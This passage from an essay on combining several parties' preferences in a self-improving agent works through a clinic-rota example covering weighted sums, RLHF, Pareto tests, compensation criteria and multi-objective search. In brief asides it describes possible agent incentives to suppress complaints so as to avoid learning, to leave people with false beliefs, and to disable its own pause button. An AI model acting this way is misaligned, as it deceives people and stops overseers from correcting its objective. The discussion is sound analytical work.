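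*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly shows that a sum of rewards can represent preferences only if they satisfy an additivity axiom as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that Bowling and colleagues have settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that a single reward cannot encode goals that allow for incomparable or incommensurable values.

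These results cover only part of the clinic's problem. Bowling and colleagues start from one preference ordering, either the agent's or its designer's. The clinic has three parties with different orderings and must first combine them. The clinic can also meet some of Vamplew and colleagues' concerns by keeping three separate scores and adding them only when it decides whether to accept a candidate.

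### An agent that is unsure of its utility function

The clinic may not know how much the night staff should count. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, suggested giving an agent a pool of possible utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given what the agent has observed. LessWrong's *value learning* compares the design to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The agent values a history h at

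Σ P(u | h) u(h)

where the sum covers every function u in the pool and P(u | h) is the probability of u given h.

Suppose the pool contains two averages, one for management and patients and one for all three parties. If the agent gives the three-party average a probability of q, the night staff's effective weight is q/3. The agent prefers C to A once q exceeds about 37%. Complaints about lost evenings could raise q past that point, and the agent would then change its choice without anyone editing its goals.

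Hibbard observes that Dewey's weighted sum is itself a utility function, so a single fixed function can replace the pool. The agent can still learn, because the function takes the whole history as its input, including the complaints. But the designers decide at the start what can count as evidence and what that evidence can change. A bad rule can even give the agent a reason to avoid learning. If the rule treats silence as proof that the night staff don't count, A is worth 62.5 without complaints, while C is worth only 56 after complaints have shown that the night staff do count, so the agent would do better by suppressing the complaints.

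The agent also can't learn to give weight to a party that every function in the pool leaves out. Suppose candidate C would burden the emergency department of the nearby hospital, and no function in the pool gives the hospital any weight. The hospital's weight in the sum is then zero, whatever the probabilities. A pool of all possible functions would include some that count the hospital, but the agent would still need a rule that treats crowding there as evidence for those functions. Designers who never thought of the hospital are unlikely to have written such a rule.

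Hibbard's own design depends on an explicit list of people. One agent learns a model of the world, including the people in it, without acting on the world. A second agent uses the model of each listed person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1, and maximises the average rating. Anyone not on the list has no effect on the average. The ratings are based on people's present values, so the second agent can't raise its score by making people easier to please. The designers write the first list, and Hibbard suggests that the people on it could later decide by consensus who else to add.

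### Learning one reward from people who disagree

A common way to learn a utility function is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of outputs, and the developers fit a reward r so that the probability of someone preferring x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats all the answers as if they came from one person. But answers can depend on hidden context, meaning something missing from the data, such as who gave each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that in that case the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

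The clinic's versions show how this can go wrong. Suppose equal numbers of people from each party compare every pair of versions and always choose the one better for them. A version gets one point for each version a party ranks below it and half a point for each tie.

| Version | Management | Patients | Night staff | Total | Total with two more versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
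| A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |

C wins at first. The last column shows the result after the agent proposes two more versions, at (65, 45, 28) and (64, 44, 27). Every party ranks both below A, yet adding them moves A ahead of C. Management ranks both between A and C, which widens A's lead over C in that ranking, while the other two parties rank both below A and C. A self-improving agent generates the versions that people compare, so it could skew the learned ranking by accident.

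Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as they do in an election. They propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score, so that a wide range reveals hidden disagreement. In their experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

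Comparisons can also hide how strongly people prefer one version to another. Suppose a version at (52, 52, 20) competes with the incumbent. If people always choose what is better for them, two thirds of the answers favour the new version, even though the average score falls from 50 to 41.3. Answers reveal more about the strength of preferences when people sometimes make mistakes. If each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with r equal to a tenth of their score, management and patients choose almost at random because they have little at stake, while the night staff nearly always choose the incumbent. Only about 38% of answers then favour the new version. If r is twice the score, people nearly always choose what is better for them, and the share rises to 65%.

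*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. It defines distortion as the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Distortion depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices follow their utilities. The best guarantee any method can give is a distortion of about β/2, which Nash Learning from Human Feedback achieves. RLHF's distortion is at least about β. If training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as RLHF usually does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compare. These are worst cases, but they mean that a reward learned from everyone's answers may be far from the weighted sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

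*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) keeps a single objective but doesn't average. The method sorts the comparisons into groups with similar preferences, learns a reward for each group, and trains the model to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. The paper reports average win rates more than 16% higher than with conventional RLHF in tests on GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. Win rates for minority groups improved by over 33%, and majority groups did no worse.

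A clinic that followed this rule would reject C, whose lowest score is 48, because the incumbent's is 50. It would also rank B and the incumbent equally, although B is a Pareto improvement. A party that supplied no comparisons would have no learned reward, so the method could not protect it.

### Can a clinic compare one party's points with another's?

A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying the night staff's scores by ten would not change the preferences they describe. But it would change which version has the highest total, unless the staff's weight were also divided by ten. Equal weights therefore mean something only if a point is worth the same to each party, and no party's preferences between lotteries can establish that.

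Hibbard agrees that there is no rigorous basis for simply adding different people's utilities, but argues that refusing to combine them would be worse, because a powerful AI system could then serve only one person, who would in effect be a dictator. Hibbard puts everyone's utility on the same scale from 0 to 1 and compares this to "one person, one vote".

The clinic could do something similar by scoring each party's least preferred of the four versions 0 and its most preferred 1. C would average 0.8, A 0.5, B 0.4 and the incumbent 0.33, so C would still win. But this gives every party's gap between best and worst the same weight, even if one party hardly cares and another stands to lose its childcare. Rating a much wider range of futures, as Hibbard proposes, would show that some people have little at stake in the rota, but it would not stop them from exaggerating to gain influence.

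### Impossibility theorems against a complete ranking

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking at all. The argument uses theorems from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In one theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, four plausible conditions lead to a contradiction:

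1. Some population in which everyone is equally and extremely well off is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
2. Making all of these people slightly better off and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. If there are enough added people, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal, at a level just above that of the added people.
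4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly better off, while their lives are still barely worth living, is an improvement.

The last three conditions imply that the final population is better than the original one, but the first implies that it is not. No complete, transitive ranking can therefore satisfy all four.

Eckersley proposes making the ranking uncertain. One way is to leave some comparisons open. There must be at least two, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison from the others. Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Any one ranking fails at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of failure add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. For a cycle of n + 1 conditions, this lower bound is 1/(n + 1).

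Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't avoid the problem, because a complete ranking will violate one of the conditions no matter how the system acquired it. Some philosophers give up one of the conditions, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while there is so little agreement about it.

These theorems don't apply to a choice among rotas for a fixed group of people. They could apply to a system that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, since Eckersley notes that such a system trades off patients' life span, quality of life and fertility. Eckersley thinks similar problems are likely with almost any competing goals, such as freedom and knowledge. Eckersley also points out that researchers have proved impossibility results about fairness in decision-making.

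An agent with an uncertain ranking still has to run some version. If it averaged over the possible rankings, as Dewey's agent does with utility functions, it would have a complete ranking again. Eckersley suggests that a system could act on the option most likely to be best only if that option leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask people to decide. At the clinic, the incumbent would keep running while people considered a doubtful candidate. This rule is workable if people have time to answer, but it favours the incumbent whenever they don't.

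### What a sum does about inequality

The six small updates described earlier took the clinic from (50, 50, 50) to (74, 68, 20), and the equal-weight average rose at every step. Critics object that a weighted sum lets one party's gains offset another's losses, however badly off the second party becomes.

Hibbard considers maximising the lowest rating, a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, but rejects it because if one person is inconsolably unhappy, the agent can do nothing to raise the minimum and has no reason to help anyone else. Hibbard instead applies a function f to each rating before averaging. Because f increases more slowly at higher ratings, a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. The clinic's six updates still count as progress if f is the square root, since the average rises from 0.707 to 0.711 with scores divided by 100, but they count as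 a loss if f is the logarithm.

Harsanyi's theorem shows that this adjustment can make an agent overrule a preference that every party shares. Suppose the clinic can give two parties 45 each, or toss a coin and give one of them 90 and the other 10. If the scores are utilities, both parties prefer the coin toss, because each expects 50 from it. But an agent that maximises the expected sum of logarithms chooses 45 each, because that sum is 7.61 for the equal split and 6.80 for the toss. Defenders of the weighted sum consider this choice irrational. Defenders of equality can reply that the toss will leave one party with 10, and that a clinic has good reason to prevent this.

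The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose two versions are equally good overall, but one favours the patients and the other favours the night staff. A weighted sum gives the same score to choosing one outright and to tossing a coin, although the coin gives both parties a chance. Preferring the coin violates Independence, so Harsanyi's theorem excludes this kind of fairness.

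### Human power as the single objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) design a single objective that gives priority to the worst off. It measures how many different goals each person could achieve. The agent considers a wide range of possible goals, each an event that a person might want to bring about. It doesn't need to know what anyone actually wants and never tries to guess.

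For each person h and possible goal g, the agent estimates V(h, g), the probability that h would achieve g if h tried. The estimate allows for h's mistakes, limited information and expectations of other people. The agent then calculates

X(h) = Σ V(h, g)²

over all possible goals g. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of k goals has X = k, and Heitzig and Potham express this person's power as log₂ k bits. Squaring rewards reliability: a choice between two certain outcomes gives X = 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives X = 1.

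The agent's reward at each moment is

U = −( Σ 1/X(h) )^η

where the sum covers all the people and η is slightly above 1, which discourages the agent from sacrificing people's power at one time for more at another. Under this formula, no gain to someone who already has at least two reliable options can make up for reducing another person from two to one.

Suppose each of the clinic's parties can now reliably achieve 8 goals, and candidate A would change this to 16 for management, 10 for patients and 2 for the night staff. The total would rise from 24 to 28, but the sum of 1/X would rise from 0.375 to about 0.66, so the agent would reject A. Because V is a probability, everyone's power is on the same scale. This avoids comparing how strongly people feel, but it also ignores which goals matter to them, so an evening with one's children counts the same as any other reachable goal.

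Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid world in which a locked door separated a human from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but the experiment included only one human, so it did not test how the objective divides power between people.

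They also identify some less welcome incentives. The agent might leave people with false beliefs about one another if that helped them achieve more goals. It might gain more power than the people it was helping. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable its own pause button, which would make it harder for people to correct a mistake in the objective or add someone it had left out.

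## The case for accepting only changes that harm no party

An agent that adds up scores needs to know how many points for management make up for a point taken from the night staff. The Pareto test makes that question unnecessary, because under it no party may lose anything. If uᵢ(v) is party i's score under version v, the agent replaces the incumbent s with a candidate c only if

uᵢ(c) ≥ uᵢ(s) for every party i, and uⱼ(c) > uⱼ(s) for at least one party j

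At the clinic, only B passes. B would also fail a stricter rule that required every party to gain, because it gives the night staff nothing.

Requiring that at least one party gain keeps the agent from switching back and forth between versions that each party considers equally good. Hibbard defends a similar requirement for self-modification in general by asking why an agent should make the effort to modify itself for no improvement.

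### No weights and no rate of exchange

The test depends only on whether a change leaves each party better off, worse off or the same. Multiplying the night staff's scores by ten, or taking their square roots, doesn't affect the results because the staff still prefer the same versions. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that science has no way to compare one person's happiness with another's, which undermined the utilitarian practice of adding utilities. According to Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice*, the Pareto criterion survived this objection because it requires neither a numerical measure of happiness nor comparisons between people. The criterion also removes one reason to exaggerate. The night staff gain nothing by describing a loss of 2 points as a loss of 40, though they could still block a change by inventing a loss.

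A Pareto improvement raises every weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. Any other change either leaves every party's score the same or lowers some party's score, and a sum that gives that party enough weight will then fall. The Pareto test therefore accepts exactly the changes that raise every such sum, so people who disagree about the weights can all support them. But the test is also very strict, because it rejects a change if even one such sum doesn't rise. The agent must reject C, for example, even though C beats the incumbent unless the night staff have more than about 83% of the total weight.

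In a 1985 Tanner Lecture, the economist Amartya Sen calls this kind of ranking a "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as C and the incumbent. These gaps can lead an agent to a worse version only if it switches freely between versions it can't rank. Under the Pareto test, it keeps the incumbent instead.

### Consent at every step

Each party has reason to agree to every accepted change, because none of them harms it. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliaments approve spending together with the taxes to pay for it, by unanimous vote. According to Thomas's *Knut Wicksell* (2023), he wanted taxation to be as fair as voluntary exchange, in which nobody has to pay more for something than they believe it is worth.

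James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock later built a theory of constitutions on the same idea. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they argue that under unanimity a person can expect others not to harm them, since they can block any decision that would. *The Rule of Unanimity*, the next chapter of their book, concludes that a rational person would always support unanimity if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort.

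The protection also lasts over any number of updates. If s₀ is the version at the start and sₜ is the version after t accepted changes, then for every party i

uᵢ(sₜ) ≥ uᵢ(sₜ₋₁) ≥ … ≥ uᵢ(s₀)

A rule that accepts only changes that harm no party would have blocked the first of the six small updates that lowered the night staff's score from 50 to 20. But the rule can block only losses that show up in the scores, so a loss too small for the clinic to detect could recur with every update.

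Asking the parties each time would also be slow, since a search of 80 versions with ten parties would require 800 answers. Buchanan and Tullock accept in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that the time and effort of reaching agreement normally mean settling for less than unanimity. An agent could avoid the delay by estimating the scores itself, but then the parties would not have agreed to anything.

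### How often does a change harm nobody?

Suppose each of n parties is equally likely to gain or lose from a proposed change, independently of the others. The chance that nobody loses is then (1/2)ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three parties and about 0.1% for ten. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues use the same reasoning to calculate how often one of two random options is at least as good as the other on every objective. They add that this chance rises if the objectives are positively correlated and falls if they conflict.

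Other assumptions are more favourable. Many changes leave some parties unaffected, so suppose that each party is equally likely to gain, lose or be unaffected. Or suppose that each party receives its own random benefit but bears the same random cost as everyone else, with the benefits and the cost drawn independently from one continuous distribution. All n parties then gain only if the cost is the smallest of the n + 1 draws, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1).

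| Parties | Gain or loss, equally likely | Gain, loss or no effect, equally likely | Separate benefits, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 4.8% |

In the coin-toss case with ten parties, a run of 80 proposals, the same length as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would have only about a 7.5% chance of producing at least one acceptable change. With a shared cost, it would probably produce several. A self-improving agent can also look for waste, as the agent did when it found the double bookings that B corrects, rather than propose changes at random.

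Eventually the agent's current version becomes Pareto-optimal, meaning any available change that helps one party harms another, so none can pass. This happens sooner with more parties. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how many options were Pareto-optimal in artificial problems with ten yes-or-no design choices. The share was under 5% with two objectives, about 50% with seven and over 99% with twenty. If an agent had twenty parties whose interests were as unrelated as those objectives, it would usually have no acceptable changes from the start.

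### What the refusals cost

Experiments on automated negotiation give some idea of how much an agent loses by refusing every trade-off. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003), two software negotiators had to agree on a contract with 100 possible clauses. Each negotiator's utility depended on which pairs of clauses the contract contained. A mediator repeatedly added or removed one clause at random, and the change stood only if both negotiators gained. This rule is almost the Pareto test with two parties.

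Under the strict rule, the final contracts averaged 86% of the highest total utility the experimenters could find, and in a typical run the mediator found only two acceptable changes. The average rose to 98% when both negotiators sometimes accepted losses, especially small or early ones. But the strict rule also reached 98% in a version where the clauses didn't interact. It did badly mainly when a good contract required several clauses that were unattractive on their own.

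In *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization* (2019), Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues tested a rule even closer to the Pareto test. Two internet providers had to assign radio channels to their Wi-Fi access points, and each accepted any proposal that gave it at least as much utility as the last agreement. In the smallest networks, this rule did as well as a search that tolerated losses. In the largest randomly arranged networks, it reached a total utility of 188, compared with 208 for the tolerant search and 86 for a random assignment. The strict rule achieved about 84% of the tolerant search's gain over random assignment. Both experiments had only two parties, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would fare with ten.

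Being the only tolerant party is risky. When only one of Klein and colleagues' two negotiators accepted losses, it ended with 51% of its own best possible utility and the strict one with 99%. Two strict negotiators got about 73% each, and two tolerant ones got 84% each. Each negotiator therefore does better by being strict whatever the other does, although both do better if both are tolerant than if both are strict. A party at the clinic that gave up its veto while the others kept theirs could lose out in the same way.

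### Stopping short of the best version

Suppose another change guarantees the night staff one free evening a week. It would lower management's score by 3 points, raise the night staff's by 5 and leave the patients' unchanged. Neither this change nor C passes the Pareto test alone, because this one makes management worse off and C lowers the night staff's score by 2 points. But if their effects add up, the two together score (57, 60, 53), which is better for everyone than the incumbent.

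An agent that tries one change at a time would adopt B, at (52, 51, 50), and then stop. B is Pareto-optimal among the versions the agent can reach in one step, but the combined version would give management 5 more points, patients 9 and the night staff 3. A sequence of Pareto improvements can therefore end well below the Pareto front.

The agent can reduce this problem by building on versions that fail the test, as the Darwin Gödel Machine builds on versions that score below their parents. It would adopt a descendant only if that descendant passes the test against the current version. No party loses anything while the failed versions stay in a test environment. This search takes more work, and it still won't find every useful combination.

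Klein and colleagues similarly let the mediator provisionally pursue contracts that a negotiator had rejected. The mediator reached about 99% of the optimum once the negotiators also reported whether their votes were strong or weak. But it could now override a weak objection, so the outcome no longer had each party's consent. A negotiator who called every vote strong also got 93% of its best utility, while an honest one got 66%. Honest negotiators did better after the experimenters limited how many more of these disputes one negotiator could win than the other.

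### The order of proposals

Even a thorough search can end with a poor result because each accepted change raises the standard for the next. From (50, 50, 50), both (80, 50, 50) and (60, 60, 60) pass, but the agent keeps whichever comes up first. It can't switch from (80, 50, 50) to (60, 60, 60) because management would lose 20 points, and it can't switch the other way because patients and the night staff would each lose 10. Both versions total 180, so an equal-weight sum ranks them equally.

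Adopting one version first can also rule out a far better one. Suppose management can get at most 80, and the agent adopts (80, 50, 50) and later discovers a version at (79, 90, 90). It must reject the new version because management would lose one point, even though patients and the night staff would each gain 40. This time, the version the agent keeps is Pareto-optimal.

Whoever controls the proposals therefore has considerable power. A manager who chooses what the agent works on could start with changes to room use and put off changes to rotas. Every change would pass, and the other parties would never have a loss to complain about. The agent could unintentionally have the same effect. If its earliest successes gave it good tools for filling rooms, it would probably propose more changes of that kind.

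Klein and colleagues found that the first 100 proposals in their negotiations determined between 40% and 60% of the final total utility. No experiment has measured this effect in self-improving agents, but early proposals may matter just as much for an agent whose first changes tend to be its largest.

Order would matter less if the clinic collected candidates for a month and compared them together. It would still have to choose between (80, 50, 50) and (60, 60, 60), since both pass. It could pick the version whose smallest gain is largest, which is (60, 60, 60). That would require comparing a point for one party with a point for another, but only to decide how to divide gains, not to justify a loss.

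### An unjust starting point

A rule that forbids losses protects people who already have too much as well as people who have too little. Suppose the clinic had adopted A, at (70, 55, 30), before it introduced the Pareto test, and the agent then found a version at (68, 70, 70). The night staff would gain 40 points and patients 15, but management would lose 2, so the agent would have to reject it.

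Sen criticises Pareto optimality for much the same reason, saying that a society can be "Pareto optimal and still perfectly disgusting". Frontline's *Recognition of complexity leads to humane solutions* explains that economists who rule out all comparisons between people have only the Pareto principle left. They must then treat all states in which nobody can gain without someone else losing as equally good, however unequal those states are.

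Defenders of the test can answer that it governs only what the agent may do by itself, and that people can correct the starting point separately. Wicksell took this view of taxation. According to Thomas, Wicksell combined his unanimity rule with a proposal for confiscatory inheritance taxes, which would give people more equal opportunities before they began to bargain. The clinic's owners could likewise restore the old rota themselves and let the agent continue from (50, 50, 50). This works only if somebody has the authority to impose a loss on management and can decide which starting point is fair. Until somebody does so, the test lets management block the agent from repairing the damage.

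### Parties missing from the list

In the rule, "every party" means every party on a list that someone has written. If the clinic lists only management and patients, candidate A passes, because 70 and 55 are both above 50. The test then protects the night staff no better than a score that leaves them out, and it would not detect any harm to the nearby hospital either.

A group's average can also hide a member's loss. If a new rota gives one member of the night staff, Anna, 20 more points and takes 20 from her colleague Ben, the group's average stays at 50 and the change may pass. Listing employees individually would protect Ben but block more changes. If each of 40 employees independently had an even chance of being harmed by a change, fewer than one change in a trillion would pass.

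An agent that applied the test to changes in the list of parties could also refuse to add anyone, much as an agent with a fixed utility function can. Adding the hospital would let it veto later updates that would benefit management and patients. If the agent counted those missed gains as losses, the list would never grow. The clinic can avoid this by keeping the list where the agent can't edit it.

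### Compensating the losers

Wicksell thought that useful projects would rarely fail for lack of unanimity if parliaments could adjust who paid for them. He argued that if a project creates more utility than it costs, there is always, in theory, a way to share the cost that everyone would approve. If nobody can find one, the project probably wasn't worth its cost. The guaranteed evening makes C acceptable in this way. Guaranteed evenings could make even A acceptable: four of them would lower management's score by 12 points and restore the 20 that the night staff lose, giving (58, 55, 50).

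To arrange this, the clinic has to know how large the losses are, which again gives the parties a reason to exaggerate. The night staff could claim that they lose 10 points under C and ask for two or three free evenings instead of one. They could also hold out for most of management's gain. Wicksell himself considered obstruction by a minority with a veto a threat to just taxation, and would have accepted approximate unanimity. Researchers have also applied the Pareto idea to the bargaining itself. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that each ends up at least as well off as it would have been, however the original bargaining would have gone.

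Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, warn that the expense of arranging and paying compensation could make a highly desirable project highly undesirable. They suggest applying the Pareto principle to a whole portfolio of projects instead.

For example, suppose each of three updates gives two parties 5 points and takes 2 from the third, with a different loser each time. Each update fails on its own, but together they raise the parties' scores from (50, 50, 50) to (58, 58, 58). The clinic would need to be able to undo the first update if the others were never made. A portfolio doesn't compensate a party that loses every time, so the six small updates, which all harmed the night staff, would fail together as well as separately.

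### Possible compensation and Scitovsky's reversal

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that a change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never pay them. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread, as Allan Feldman recounts in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Kaldor thought an economist could recommend the repeal without saying whether the landowners should be compensated, which he considered a political question.

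Candidate A passes the Kaldor–Hicks test because management could pay for four guaranteed evenings and still have 58 points. But the agent would adopt A without that compensation, at (70, 55, 30), leaving the night staff 20 points worse off. The Kaldor–Hicks test prevents most stalling, but it gives up the protection against harm to any party that made the Pareto test attractive.

It can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Anna and Ben care about free evenings and free weekend days. Anna values an evening at 2 points and a weekend day at 1, while Ben values an evening at 1 and a weekend day at 2. The agent has two possible rotas:

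| Rota | Anna receives | Ben receives | Anna's points | Ben's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 evenings | 8 evenings, 4 weekend days | 4 | 16 |
| Y | 4 evenings, 8 weekend days | 2 weekend days | 16 | 4 |

Under Y, Anna could give Ben seven of her weekend days, leaving her with 9 points and him with 18. Both would be better off than under X, so the move from X to Y passes. But under X, Ben could give Anna seven of his evenings, leaving him with 9 points and her with 18. Both would be better off than under Y, so the move back passes too. If nobody actually hands anything over, an agent using this test can switch between X and Y forever, and one of them loses 12 points with each switch.

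The Pareto test allows neither switch. Actual compensation would also end the cycle. Once Anna handed over her seven days, Ben would have 18 points, and no division of rota X could give him that many without leaving Anna with fewer than her 9.

To fix this, Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the Kaldor–Hicks test and the reverse change fails it. The agent would then keep whichever of X and Y it already had. The economist Paul Samuelson objected that the result still depends too much on how people happen to divide things. Under Scitovsky's rule, rota Y beats the original X if seven weekend days in Y are moved from Anna to Ben, but X beats the original Y if seven evenings in X are moved from Ben to Anna. Samuelson would call one rota better only if it were better for every possible division, and neither rota meets that standard. Scitovsky's rule can also rank three or more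 options inconsistently, according to *Why the Kaldor-Hicks criterion can be non-transitive*.

The problem remains even if we put a price on each gain and loss. Feldman describes a 1974 result by the economist Robin Boadway, who added up how much the gainers could pay and subtracted what the losers would need in compensation. The total could be positive both for a change and for its reversal. Later work found that this happens in general when a change alters relative prices and people substitute cheaper goods for more expensive ones.

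Reversals can't occur if there is only one good to divide. If Anna and Ben cared only about free evenings, the rota with more of them in total would win whichever rota they started from. Schmitz and Zerbe argue that reversals are severely limited in practice, so a government that compares two policies may never encounter one. But a self-improving agent compares many more options, and its changes may alter several things people value at once. It could record the versions it has abandoned and refuse to return to them. Whether it stopped at X or Y would then depend on when the search ended.

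## The case for keeping several objectives and choosing among trade-offs

The clinic's agent applies the Pareto test to each version as soon as it finds it, so the clinic can end up with (80, 50, 50) or (60, 60, 60) depending on which version the agent finds first. The agent could instead keep the current version running while it searches for the whole Pareto front, and people could then choose from what it found. They might choose C, which the Pareto test rejects, but they would know that it lowers the night staff's score by 2 points.

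### Why put off the choice?

Engineers usually combine several aims into one reward by assigning points and penalties, watching how the agent behaves, and adjusting the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that engineers see only the trade-offs their numbers happen to produce and can miss a much better one. The engineers also have to guess what each number will do, since doubling the reward for power output may not double the power. This method also leaves the engineers who program a dam to decide who gets water from its reservoir, a decision that belongs to a government.

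Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a controller that had to engage a clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found some controllers better than the first study's.

People may also be unable to state their priorities in advance. According to *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023), people often work out their preferences only when they have to choose. The clinic's managers may not know how many of their own points they would give up for one more point for the night staff. But they can probably say whether they would give up 10 points so that the night staff gain 18 and patients gain 5, which is the difference between A and C.

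Separate scores also make mistakes easier to diagnose. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot breaks a vase. If the robot has a single reward, its owners can learn only that swerving would have lowered the expected reward by 3.451. With separate scores, they could learn that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. They could then ask whether the robot overestimated that risk or gave it too much weight. Vamplew and colleagues propose a regular review of this kind, in which people choose another option from the same set if the trade-off was wrong, retrain the agent if an estimate was wrong, and add an objective if one was missing.

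### How the search works

One version dominates another if it is a Pareto improvement over it. Many searches for the Pareto front are evolutionary, which means that they keep a population of candidates and repeatedly vary the better ones. *Multi-agent System for Automatic Discovery of Pareto-optimal Meta-solvers for PDEs* (2026), which applies the method to software for solving equations, uses a common procedure called non-dominated sorting:

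1. Run every candidate and record a separate score for each objective.
2. Put the candidates that no other candidate dominates in the first front. Set them aside and find the second front among the rest in the same way, and so on.
3. Select candidates front by front. When a front has more candidates than there is room for, keep those that differ most from their neighbours.
4. Change or combine the selected candidates to make new ones.
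5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The third step uses a measure called crowding distance. Suppose the clinic's agent has found A, B, C, D at (61, 59, 47) and E at (58, 57, 49). None of the five dominates another, but the agent can keep only four. For each party, it sorts the versions by score, takes the gap between the scores of a version's two neighbours, and divides it by the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The version's crowding distance is the sum of the results across the parties. D's neighbours are 10 points apart out of 18 for management, 3 out of 9 for patients and 18 out of 20 for the night staff, so its crowding distance is 1.79. E's is 0.99, so the agent drops E.

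A, B and C each have the highest or lowest score for some party. The procedure gives such versions an infinite crowding distance, so it keeps them. It would also keep a version with scores of (100, 0, 0), but only for use in further search.

### Rules for choosing from the front

Someone still has to pick a version, or write a rule that picks one. The clinic could apply any of these to A, B and C:

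| Rule | Version chosen | Night staff's score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum, equal weights | C | 48 |
| Maximin: highest score for the worst-off party | B | 50 |
| Lexicographic, management first | A | 30 |
| Lexicographic, patients first | C | 48 |
| Lexicographic, night staff first | B | 50 |
| Highest score for management, with a floor of 45 for the night staff | C | 48 |
| Smallest Chebyshev distance, equal weights | C | 48 |

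The night staff have the lowest score in all three versions, so the last column also gives the score of the worst-off party. A weighted sum allows any loss to that party if the others gain enough. Maximin gives that party absolute priority. Compared with C, the version maximin selects here scores 8 points lower for management and 9 lower for patients, but 2 higher for the night staff.

A lexicographic rule does as much as possible for the worst-off party if it ranks that party first. Otherwise it does almost nothing for that party, because the party's score matters only when options tie exactly on the scores of all higher-ranked parties, which is rare.

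A floor guarantees the night staff a minimum but doesn't protect anything they have above it. With a floor of 45, a version at (61, 60, 45) would beat C, even though management gains 1 point and the night staff lose 3. The choice also depends heavily on the floor, since the rule selects A at 30 and B at 50.

The weighted Chebyshev distance measures how far a version falls short of an ideal point, which combines the best score available for each party. For the clinic, the ideal point is (70, 60, 50). The distance of version v is

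D(v) = max over parties i of wᵢ (uᵢ* − uᵢ(v))

where uᵢ* is party i's score at the ideal point and wᵢ is its weight. With all weights equal to 1, the distance is 20 for A because of the night staff's shortfall, 18 for B because of management's, and 10 for C, also because of management's. The rule therefore favours the party furthest below its own best result, which may not be the party with the lowest score. In version B that party is management, which has the highest score of the three.

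The ideal point depends on which versions the agent has found. If the agent adds the version at (100, 0, 0), the ideal score for management rises to 100. A's distance becomes 30 and C's becomes 40, so the rule now selects A, even though nobody would choose the version that caused the change. The clinic could prevent this by fixing the ideal point in advance. But with an ideal score of 100 for every party and equal weights, the rule would be the same as maximin and would select B.

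### What a weighted sum cannot select

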